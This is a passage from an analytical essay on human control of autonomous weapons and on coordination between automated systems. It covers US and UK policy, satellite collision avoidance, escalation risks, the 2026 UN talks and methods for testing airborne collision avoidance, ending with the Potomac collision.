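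There is also no sign that the drones in the group coordinated with each other. They sent no radio signals, so they could not have divided targets by radio, though their operators may have assigned targets before launch.

### Who should control an attack, and when

The strictest position is that a person should approve each attack. Ukraine's government officially requires a human to identify and confirm the target. Supporters of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013, also want the person to have enough information and time to judge the attack, and a real chance to intervene.

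Approval is practical when the target is a parked truck or a fuel tank, because the attacker can usually wait. It is much less practical against a fast missile, when the operator may have 8 seconds to decide. Requiring approval also did not prevent the failures above, since the people who shot down the Tornado and the captain of the Vincennes all decided to fire, on wrong information. Meaningful human control explains these failures better, because under that standard their information would count as inadequate. But a crew that refused to fire whenever it lacked good information would sometimes let a real missile hit.

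David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, now favours having people supervise autonomous weapons. Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?*, which summarises his interview with the Guardian, reports that he thinks people will inevitably be on the loop instead of in it. He argues that machines could work within a moral framework that people design. In 2014, he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war, but he says faster warfare and generative AI have changed his mind.

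Supervision with a veto suits long, slow engagements with a few drones and a reliable link. The veto exists in name only when 64 drones need attention in the same minute, and jamming removes it completely. The F/A-18 shows that people may also lose a veto without noticing, so supervisors need a clear display of what the machine will do next if they stay silent.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that people exercise much of their control before an engagement. It recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, for example by keeping them away from civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise and intervene where possible. Limits set in advance take no time during the engagement. The Tornado case strongly supports them, since narrower criteria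 for anti-radiation missiles could have prevented the launch even with a badly informed crew.

Limits can fail because the situation changes after people set them. In the ten minutes that the Bakhmut drones spent flying to the front, a person walking at 5 km/h could move more than 800 metres. A drone flying 100 miles at an assumed 100 mph takes an hour to arrive, and by then a car that was far from the area at launch could be inside it. Short flights into small areas where civilians are known to be absent are much easier to justify than long ones. The weapon also has to stay within its limits. In May 2026, two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026). Limits don't help if the commander deliberately sends the drone to a petrol station.

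Certification would replace much of the live control with tests. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that software might follow the laws of war more reliably than frightened soldiers. Omand similarly proposes putting existing military ethics into a form that machines can apply, though he would keep some human oversight. By this argument, if a weapon makes fewer mistakes than people do, a human veto may only add mistakes.

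Time pressure doesn't affect certification, but certification is reliable only if the tests resemble the war. Suppose a drone correctly classifies 99% of military vehicles and 99% of civilian ones. In an area with 50 civilian vehicles for every military one, it would attack about one civilian vehicle for every two military vehicles. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, and it failed when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky. A certificate should therefore state the conditions in which it holds, making it another form of advance limit.

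The four positions are more compatible than their holders sometimes suggest. Against fast missiles, narrow criteria set beforehand offer the most protection, along with a veto for errors an operator can see quickly. When drones attack people, vehicles or buildings, an operator can usually approve each attack while the link works. If the link fails, the case for letting the drone pick a new target is weak, because the attack can normally wait for another drone.

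### American and British policy

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that select their own targets, and semi-autonomous weapons as those meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

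The directive combines several of the approaches above. It requires realistic testing, and weapons must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request more input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An exception covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These are roughly the cases where live approval is hardest, according to the arithmetic above.

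The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer still sorts weapons into the directive's categories, so that year's political pressure had not produced new definitions by then. Semafor reported in June that the United States was pushing to use fully autonomous AI-guided weapons, while a senior special operations officer urged care to ensure that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Vesti.bg reports that the 2027 budget sets aside $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, and cites former CIA director David Petraeus as saying that the United States has no doctrine for autonomous formations.

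Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, as Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports. In a recent submission to a United Nations body, the government wrote that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision and no plans for any, according to INFO7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*.

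In May 2026, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same constraints. According to Semafor's summary of the FT report, officials were considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports that Carns maintained his view was consistent with existing policy and pointed to British missiles that already find and attack targets with little human involvement.

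Carns has a reasonable argument about the wording. "Context-appropriate involvement" does not require a person to choose each target, and in some contexts it could mean very little. The statement to the United Nations is a firmer commitment, but only to supervision, which a human on the loop would satisfy. Britain could therefore let machines choose targets in many situations without formally changing its policy. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, warned that such a step would put considerable pressure on the legal framework for military operations.

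Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, over the summer, and Wes Streeting has become defence secretary (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). Policy has apparently kept the same direction, as Cole and Wilkinson write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI. In January, the ministry had already named 26 companies to develop software for Asgard, a programme meant to help forces find and strike targets faster. Their work covers the "decide" stage between sensing and striking, so human choice could shrink there even if a person still gives the final order.

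*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. This seriously weakens any argument that machines make fewer mistakes than people, because the ministry has no records of harm under human control to compare them with.

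## Coordinating with machines that another party controls

Airliners from rival companies, or even from hostile countries, can coordinate through TCAS. The system relies on both aircraft following the same standard, each sending honest messages, and both crews wanting to avoid a collision. The shared wish to avoid a collision largely keeps the messages honest, because an aircraft that sent "do not pass below" and then climbed would endanger its own passengers when the other aircraft climbed too.

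Satellite operators also want to avoid collisions, but they have no common standard for deciding who moves, and some don't share their plans. Opposing armies may want to destroy each other's machines, so none of the three assumptions is safe.

### Satellites that dodge by themselves

Satellites in low orbit can meet at up to about 15 km a second, so their operators rely on predictions made hours or days ahead. A satellite usually dodges by firing its thrusters along its direction of travel half an orbit before the predicted collision, which changes its height on the far side of the Earth:

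change in height = 2 × change in speed × orbital period ÷ π

If a satellite with an orbital period of 5,450 seconds speeds up by 0.1 metres per second, it rises by about 350 metres. Suppose two such satellites at the same height are due to meet where their orbits cross, and the software on each responds with this manoeuvre. Each arrives 350 metres higher and about a tenth of a second late, so they still collide. Airliners face the same problem, but the satellites' warning comes so early that they don't need to choose opposite directions. One can stay on its course, provided that both operators know which one.

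The European Space Agency (ESA) and SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites, had no such rule in 2019. On 28 August they exchanged emails about a predicted close approach between a Starlink satellite and Aeolus, an ESA satellite that measured winds. The estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000. Operators commonly act when the chance reaches 1 in 10,000, and SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move its satellite. The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said afterwards that a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages. On 2 September, ESA raised Aeolus's orbit by 350 metres.

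People had ample time to settle this, five days. But SpaceX's silence after the estimate rose could have meant that it still planned to leave the satellite where it was, that it was about to move it, or that nobody had read the message. SpaceX's earlier reply gave ESA some reason to expect the Starlink satellite to hold its course. If Starlink's software had moved the satellite in response to the new estimate, it might have undone ESA's manoeuvre.

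NASA and SpaceX removed this ambiguity in an agreement in March 2021. Starlink satellites maneuver to avoid a collision, and NASA's normally stay on course. The operators don't need to exchange messages during an encounter, but the rule doesn't work if the Starlink satellite's thrusters have failed, so NASA has to know which Starlink satellites cannot maneuver. SpaceX has good reason to comply, because a collision would scatter debris through orbits its own satellites use. But agreements between pairs of operators don't scale well, because fifty operators would need 1,225 of them.

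Operators also disagree about which satellite should move, because a manoeuvre uses propellant and can interrupt a satellite's work. An operator can even gain by falsely claiming that its satellite cannot manoeuvre, an incentive that does not exist under TCAS.

Starlink satellites currently do much of the manoeuvring to avoid collisions with other operators' satellites. SpaceX has set them to move at a collision risk of about one in a million or less, so they usually move long before another operator would consider doing so. The company reported some 144,000 manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025. This informal arrangement works only while one side is much more cautious. Two large constellations with the same low threshold could both move in response to the same warning, and China and Amazon are building large constellations too.

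Practice in 2025 and 2026 has been uneven. In October 2025, NASA's Alvin Drew said that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a close approach and proposed that NASA hold still while the Chinese satellite moved. Drew said this was China's first such offer, though NASA had made similar ones for years. Two months later, a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and a SpaceX executive complained that nobody had coordinated with the company. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it had checked the launch for conflicts and that the approach came almost 48 hours after the satellite separated from the rocket. Both statements can be true, because a check at launch does not determine which satellite should move two days later.

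SpaceX described another case in early 2026. A satellite whose operator did not share its plans changed course five hours before passing a Starlink satellite, which cut the predicted distance between them from about 9 km to 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned a dodge within an hour. SpaceX was promoting its own tracking service, so the example is favourable. Even so, if the dodge had to start 45 minutes before the approach, people still had more than three hours to telephone each other. They needed a number to call and a rule for what to do if nobody answered.

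### When opposing weapons react to each other

Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Army of None* that opposing weapons could start or widen a fight that no leader wanted. Speed is an advantage in combat, so each side lets its machines respond without waiting for approval. Each side also keeps its software secret, so neither can test how its machines will interact with the enemy's. If they interact badly, the fighting may escalate faster than commanders can understand it.

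Suppose side A's machines answer each attack with *a* times the force they received, and side B's with *b* times. Each round of attack and reply then multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 1.3, the product is 1.17, and the force grows more than a hundredfold in 30 rounds, or one minute at two seconds a round. A's designers might well think their rule calms the fighting, because their machines always answer with less force than they received. They cannot discover the problem from their own software, because it depends on *b*, which B keeps secret.

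In 2011, one Amazon seller's software priced a biology book at 0.9983 times a second seller's price, while the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The price reached more than $23 million before anyone intervened.

Scharre's main example is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. American regulators found that an investment fund's program began selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, and much of that fall happened within minutes. The Chicago exchange's software then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later added automatic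 halts for individual shares.

Five seconds was long enough because all the traders dealt through the exchange, which could stop everyone at once. The pause put no trader at a disadvantage, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. In a war, no one can halt both armies at once, and a missile strike can't be undone.

An army can stop its own weapons, which sets *a* to zero. This ends the exchange if B's machines only answer attacks, but if B has also ordered an advance, the halt lets that advance proceed. A unilateral halt is therefore right in an accident but possibly disastrous in a real attack, and in the first minute a commander may be unable to tell which is happening. This seems to be the central point of the comparison, and it weakens the remedy more than the diagnosis.

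Halts can also bring on what they are meant to prevent. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after many traders apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. A commander who expected a ceasefire to be imposed might likewise rush to attack before it began.

In another respect, the comparison exaggerates the danger. Orders to sell shares travel almost instantly and cost little, whereas weapons take time to reach their targets and are limited in number. A drone at 100 mph takes 36 minutes to cover 60 miles. Software could turn a skirmish between nearby forces into a battle within a minute, but a larger war would normally need further orders, which leaders can refuse to give. When Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were out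 of proportion to the loss of a drone. Using uncrewed machines may therefore make incidents more frequent but also easier to forgive.

There is no well-documented case of opposing autonomous weapons starting a war by accident, so the evidence is mostly analogy and simulation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, reports a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game with human players shows that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

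### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

Horowitz and Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft, modelled on one that the American and Soviet navies signed in 1972. The naval agreement required captains to keep clear of one another's formations, to use recognised signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships, but it did not limit the number or type of ships. The two navies also met every year to discuss complaints in private. A version for autonomous craft might forbid software to point weapons or aim a fire-control radar at another country's vessel in peacetime, and might specify which craft gives way.

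The 1972 agreement lasted because its rules were easy to follow and both navies had crews at risk. The second reason is weaker for drones, since losing one costs only money, but states with many expensive craft at sea would still benefit from similar rules. The agreement never stopped a government that wanted a collision, however. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

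Autonomous craft would make deception easier, because a state could order a ramming and blame the software. The other side could ask for the craft's records, but these might reveal military secrets, and the owner could edit them. A better rule would hold a state responsible for what its machines do, whether or not they malfunctioned. Blaming the software would then gain the state little, and it would have a reason to test its machines properly.

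### Signals and keep-out distances

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous craft. A light or radio signal could show a nearby crew that no person was steering, so the crew wouldn't expect a hand signal or see a sudden turn as a threat. States would use such a signal in peacetime if it made others give their craft more room. In war, a signal that reveals the craft's position or how it will respond would help the enemy, so states would probably switch it off.

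False signals would do more harm than missing ones. A crewed vessel could signal that it is autonomous so that others excuse its aggressive manoeuvres, or an autonomous vessel could signal that it is crewed to make an enemy hesitate. Machines should therefore never treat the signal as proof of peaceful intent, only as a reason to take more care.

Keep-out distances give people time. If two boats close at a combined 40 metres per second and an officer needs 90 seconds to ask what the other boat is doing, the warning line has to lie 3.6 km outside the range at which the software may fire. For two jets closing at 500 metres per second, it has to lie 45 km outside that range. Such distances are practical around an aircraft carrier in the open sea, but hardly practical in a narrow strait.

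A state can use its own radar to check whether others keep their distance, and it keeps its own craft back if it wants the same treatment. It will refuse to keep away if doing so seems to concede a claim to the water. The 1972 agreement set no fixed distances for surveillance ships. A state can deceive others by making repeated small intrusions, or by sending false satellite-navigation signals that put a craft on the wrong side of the line. A craft that crosses the line should therefore trigger a warning and a call to a person, but the crossing alone should not permit an attack.

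### Hotlines and slower defaults

A hotline lets leaders explain an incident before they retaliate. Keeping one costs little, and each side may someday need it to explain its own mistake. But a state may show anger by refusing to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A caller can also try to gain time for a second attack by claiming that the first was an accident, so an explanation is more credible if the caller visibly withdraws its machines too.

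A call between the two sides will usually come too late to prevent the first incident. In March 2023, the United States said a Russian fighter had collided with one of its Reaper drones over the Black Sea; Russia denied any contact. The countries' defence ministers spoke the next day. Their call could help to prevent a second incident, but it came too late to save the drone and did not settle what had happened.

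Of the remedies, slower default actions depend least on the other side. A state could let its machines shoot down incoming missiles at once but require a person's approval before they attack the ship or battery that fired them. Interception destroys the missile without attacking the enemy, so it doesn't add to *a* in the multiplication above. Slowing interception itself would do more harm than good, because a ship under attack could lose its chance of a second shot at the missile.

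A state has its own reasons to adopt this rule, which also protects against false tracks and faulty classification. Relying on the enemy to do the same is harder, because outsiders cannot see a delay in software and the enemy can remove it overnight. If the enemy learns the length of the delay, it can try to destroy the launchers before approval arrives. A force can safely wait for approval only if it can survive a first attack, so protecting or dispersing launchers may do more to sustain slow defaults than a promise would.

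### The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The states did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

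The states did not vote on this, because the convention works by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that an Ireland-led group of 50 states wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027.

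Counts of the supporters differ because they measure different things. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' existing text. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports around 100 in favour of binding rules. A News quotes the Red Cross as saying that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed an October resolution calling for negotiation of "an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, which may be partly why that number is so much larger.

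Supporters of binding rules argued that autonomous weapons raise new problems that need new law. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war. That would let states act at once, but it would give them no reason to trust that an opponent's machines follow similar limits.

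The positions in between are harder to establish. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that European and NATO states, China and Iran expressed support or readiness for a new protocol. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea as opponents of a binding law. This is hard to reconcile with Bot Mutiny's report that France and Germany had joined the 50 states asking for a strict negotiating mandate. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate without agreeing to be bound by the result. All states also risked little by expressing support, since they could expect Russia to block a strong text.

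Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed. At first, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 am, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

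According to Antena 3, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegates looked for a compromise. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text. Both accounts can be true, since a delegation can look for a compromise and still want a weak agreement.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which ones states can regulate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. The wording does allow for one, but the new text also requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block a binding result in 2028. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate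 to negotiate a binding treaty.

Even a binding treaty might do little about opposing machines that react to each other. The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without further intervention. Such a system may combine several weapons, but two opposing systems do not become one when they meet. In Scharre's scenario, each may behave predictably alone but unpredictably when it meets the other. Limits on where and how long such weapons operate would still help by making these encounters rarer.

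Some supporters now want to negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. A majority could then adopt strict rules without Russia's consent. But Russia and the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the armies whose machines most need common rules. Two governments that would both reject a ban might still sign an incidents agreement, which would commit them to much less and needs only their two signatures.

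## Testing whether the arrangement works

Accidents are too rare to show whether a collision avoidance system works. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports currently have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and these aircraft fly a little over 75 million hours a year. A regulator who compared two designs by waiting for collisions would see one about every nine years. Testers therefore simulate large numbers of close encounters and count how often the system prevents a near collision.

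### The risk ratio

The standard measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) ÷ P(near collision without it)

A near collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten would be an actual collision, but testers count near collisions because they can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. They divide the number of near collisions with the system by the number without it. A ratio of 0.1 means that the system cuts near collisions by a factor of ten, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more than it prevents.

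The simulated encounters have to resemble real ones. Researchers search radar recordings for pairs of aircraft that came close and fit a statistical model, called an encounter model, to those cases. The models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. One part of such a model draws a starting situation at random, and the other draws how each aircraft's movement changes from moment to moment. If controllers are in contact with the aircraft, the model draws the two flight paths together, since controllers often turn one aircraft because of the other. For aircraft flown by eye, it draws the paths separately.

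A computer then flies each encounter once without the system and once with it, from the same starting point. Kuchar and Drumm describe a simulator that ran the certified TCAS software itself and could fly a million encounters in about 3.5 hours. It also modelled sensor errors, the crew's response and the chance that a crew sees the other aircraft. The chance of a sighting in each time step is

λ = β × A ÷ r²

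A is the visible area of the other aircraft and r is its distance, so a crew is four times as likely to see it at half the distance. The constant β depends on visibility, on how many pilots are looking, and on whether an alert has prompted them to look.

Testers run each encounter twice, with and without the system, so they can separate the near collisions it failed to prevent from those it caused. Suppose a million encounters produce 10,000 near collisions without the system and 1,000 with it, a ratio of 0.1. Of those 1,000, the system might have failed to prevent 900 and caused the other 100. Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory tested the revised reversal logic that became TCAS version 7.1 in simulated encounters where one of two equipped aircraft did not follow its advisory. In 22% of the cases where the new logic changed the outcome, it prevented a near collision, and in 2% it caused one.

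The result also depends on how the simulated pilot behaves. When the same laboratory simulated TCAS on Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft with a remote pilot, the risk ratio rose sharply once the response delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude, and could exceed 1 with long enough delays. The software was the same in every case, so a risk ratio is hard to interpret unless the tester also states how quickly and correctly the pilots responded.

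### What disobedience costs

Earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond. These two figures are enough for a rough estimate of what disobedience costs. Suppose a crew that ignores its advisory is no better protected than one without TCAS, and the two crews act independently. If a share c of crews comply, then

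risk ratio = c² ÷ 62 + 2c(1 − c) ÷ 8 + (1 − c)²

The three terms cover encounters in which both crews comply, only one complies, and neither complies. With 90% compliance they are 0.013, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.046, about a 22-fold reduction in risk. Both crews ignore their advisories in only 1% of encounters, but those encounters account for more than a fifth of the remaining risk.

Kuchar and Drumm's simulations of European airspace gave risk ratios of 0.02 when both crews responded and 0.23 when one did not. The second figure is a gain of only about 4-fold, so the 8-fold figure may be too generous to a pair in which one crew does nothing. The two estimates may also rest on different encounters. Putting both sets of figures into the formula gives:

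| Crews that comply | Gain, using 8-fold and 62-fold | Gain, using 0.23 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62-fold | 50-fold |
| 90% | 22-fold | 15-fold |
| 60% | 4.4-fold | 3.6-fold |

When compliance falls from 100% to 90%, the gain shrinks by about 65% in the first column and about 70% in the second. Better training could therefore matter as much as better software.

The assumption that crews act independently favours TCAS, because two crews in clear weather may both ignore their advisories if each believes it can see the other. If crews that ignore their advisories always met each other, 90% compliance would give a gain of less than 9-fold.

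Crews who move the wrong way make things worse than the formula suggests. If a fifth of the 10% who disobey move in the opposite direction, and this cancels all the benefit of the other crew's manoeuvre, the gain falls from 22-fold to 13-fold. In some encounters, an opposite movement even causes a collision that would not have happened if both crews had done nothing.

On the other hand, putting Eurocontrol's 38% compliance straight into the formula would give a gain of only about 2-fold, which is too pessimistic because many of the refusals came in encounters that were never dangerous. The correct input is the share of crews who comply when a near collision would otherwise happen, but such events are so rare that nobody has measured it well.

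### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. If a near collision happens once in a billion runs on average, testers need billions of runs to estimate its probability reliably. They can instead make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and give each one less weight in the estimate. For example, if a tester makes one kind of encounter 100 times as common as in reality, each near collision in it counts as a hundredth of one.

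Adaptive stress testing uses a search program to choose what goes wrong in a simulated encounter. Lee and colleagues developed it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest score. At each step of the encounter, the program picks disturbances, such as a sensor error or a sudden movement by the other aircraft. It scores well if likely disturbances lead to a near collision.

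The second condition keeps the results relevant, since almost any system fails if enough goes wrong at once. Suppose one path to a near collision needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three independent disturbances with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The second path has a probability of only 1 in 1,000,000, so the program ranks the first higher. The program keeps a tree of the choices it has tried and runs promising branches more often, but occasionally tries others in case one turns out to be better. It has to control the simulator's random numbers, but it doesn't require any information about how the avoidance software works.

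Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X to find the most likely sequences of events leading to a near collision, and reported the results to the developers while the design could still change. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system, did not. Comparing risk ratios can miss such cases, because a system that is safer on average may still be worse in some kinds of encounter.

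The tester specifies how the simulated pilot behaves. If the pilot always complies after 5 seconds, the search cannot find failures that depend on a crew responding late or disobeying. It can find them if the pilot's delay is one of the disturbances, but then the tester has to supply a realistic probability for each delay. In either case, the search may miss some serious failures.

### Proving when advice is safe

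A mathematical proof can cover every situation that meets its assumptions, including those no simulation happened to try. Suppose TCAS or ACAS X advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute 15 seconds before two aircraft meet, and the other aircraft is flying level. If h is the height of the first aircraft above the other at the time of the advisory, and the crew starts after d seconds, the formula used earlier for a single climbing aircraft gives the height difference when they meet:

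height difference = h + 25 × (15 − d) − 39 feet

The aircraft avoid a near collision if their vertical separation is at least 100 feet. If the crew starts responding within 5 seconds, the advice is always safe when the climbing aircraft begins no more than 111 feet below the other. Responding sooner or pulling up harder increases the margin. If the crew may take up to 10 seconds, the advice is guaranteed to be safe only when the climbing aircraft begins at least 14 feet above the other. Both proofs are equally rigorous, but the safe region depends on what each assumes about the pilot.

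Jeannin and colleagues (2015) did this much more generally for ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They worked out the positions and speeds for which each advisory is safe and proved the result with theorem-proving software. They then compared these safe regions with the advice in a version of the ACAS X table and found conflicts. A conflict is not always a fault in the table, because in some situations no advisory can guarantee safety. The most useful finds are the cases where the table gives unsafe advice even though a safe alternative exists.

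These proofs assume that the pilot follows the advisory within a stated delay and with at least a stated acceleration. Simple versions also assume that the other aircraft keeps flying straight. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew did not follow its advisory and the Boeing descended on its own, so a proof of this kind would not have applied to the Tupolev's advice. As Lee and colleagues note, full proofs become very hard for large systems, so analysts often have to simplify the system or prove only part of it. If the software fails to find a proof, the advice may still be safe.

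Random simulation estimates how often the system fails, stress testing shows how it is most likely to fail, and a proof identifies situations in which it cannot fail if the pilot behaves as assumed.

### Nuisance alerts and trust

A safe system can lose its users' trust because almost all of its alerts concern encounters that would have ended safely. Around Boston in 2005–06, TCAS had a recorded rate of one resolution advisory per 116 flight hours, or about seven a year for a pilot who flew 800 hours annually. At the time, airliners had about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours. Even if TCAS prevented 50 collisions for each one that still happened, only about one advisory in 17,000 at the Boston rate would have prevented a collision. A pilot could therefore follow every advisory for a whole career without learning from experience that it mattered.

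Many of these alerts are correct predictions from incomplete information, not equipment faults, so a more accurate sensor would not remove them. If one aircraft is climbing fast to level off 1,000 feet below another, TCAS projects the climb onwards and may alert the crew above. It also alerts crews who are safely keeping apart by eye.

Designers can reduce such alerts by waiting longer or requiring a closer predicted approach, but both changes leave less time in a real emergency. For ACAS X, they adjusted the penalties for collisions and alerts over 15 months, running new simulations after each set of changes. Besides the risk ratio, they measured how often the system alerted crews in harmless encounters, reversed its advice or told an aircraft to cross the other's altitude. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the American National Transportation Safety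 Board, reports that generalised FAA studies found that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and issued 65% fewer alerts. This suggests that TCAS did not strike the best possible balance between safety and alerts, since a better method could improve both at once.

Once a design has reached that balance, reducing collisions further in simulation usually requires more alerts, which can affect compliance. Suppose a more sensitive version of TCAS cuts the risk by a further 20% whenever at least one crew complies, but the extra alerts reduce compliance from 90% to 80%. By the formula above, the overall gain falls from 22-fold to about 12-fold. The more sensitive version would protect people less, even though it would do better in any test where simulated pilots always comply.

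The NTSB cites estimates that 81–87% of conflict alerts on air traffic controllers' screens are nuisances. In a study of 607 such alerts, controllers who took action had mostly done so before the alert appeared. An unneeded alert adds work but no information, and it sounds the same as one that matters.

### The Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac, about half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed, but it gave the crew no instructions for avoiding the helicopter.

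The jet was circling to land on runway 33, whose approach path passed close to a helicopter route along the river. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was still 6.5 nautical miles away and one of several aircraft with their lights on. The instructor reported seeing it and took responsibility for staying clear, probably without identifying it. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words.

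TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision. The airline had trained its pilots to look for the other aircraft after such an advisory but not to manoeuvre based on the advisory alone. The crew was in a low turn at night and had to line up with a short runway. One crew that later flew the approach in a simulator and received a traffic advisory rated its workload 7 out of 10, which is intolerable on the scale used. The accident crew seems to have noticed the helicopter about one second before impact, at a height of about 278 feet.

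TCAS gave no resolution advisory because it blocks them when an aircraft descends below 900 feet above the ground. The limit made sense for early systems, which could mistake aircraft waiting on the ground for airborne traffic and would otherwise have given arriving crews advisories about them. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. Kuchar and Drumm add that an advisory near the ground may conflict with terrain, which is still a reason for the limit. The NTSB asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving these advisories, and only one knew.

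The helicopter had no built-in collision avoidance system. Its crew had tablets that could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the sound, and army pilots rarely looked at the tablets on this route because flying so low took all their attention. The tablets would still have passed a test that checked only whether they could produce the alert.

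A risk ratio averaged over all altitudes can also hide this problem. TCAS may prevent nearly all near collisions at 5,000 feet but give no instructions at 300 feet, where much of the risk at a particular airport may be. Testers should therefore report the ratio separately for each altitude range and count the encounters in which the system has switched off its advice.

Other data did show the danger near the airport. Pilots voluntarily reported about 18 close calls a year between helicopters and aeroplanes. Position data showed the two coming within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month. The second count uses a looser definition and includes many harmless encounters, but it does not depend on anyone filing a report.

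### What a lower limit would have done

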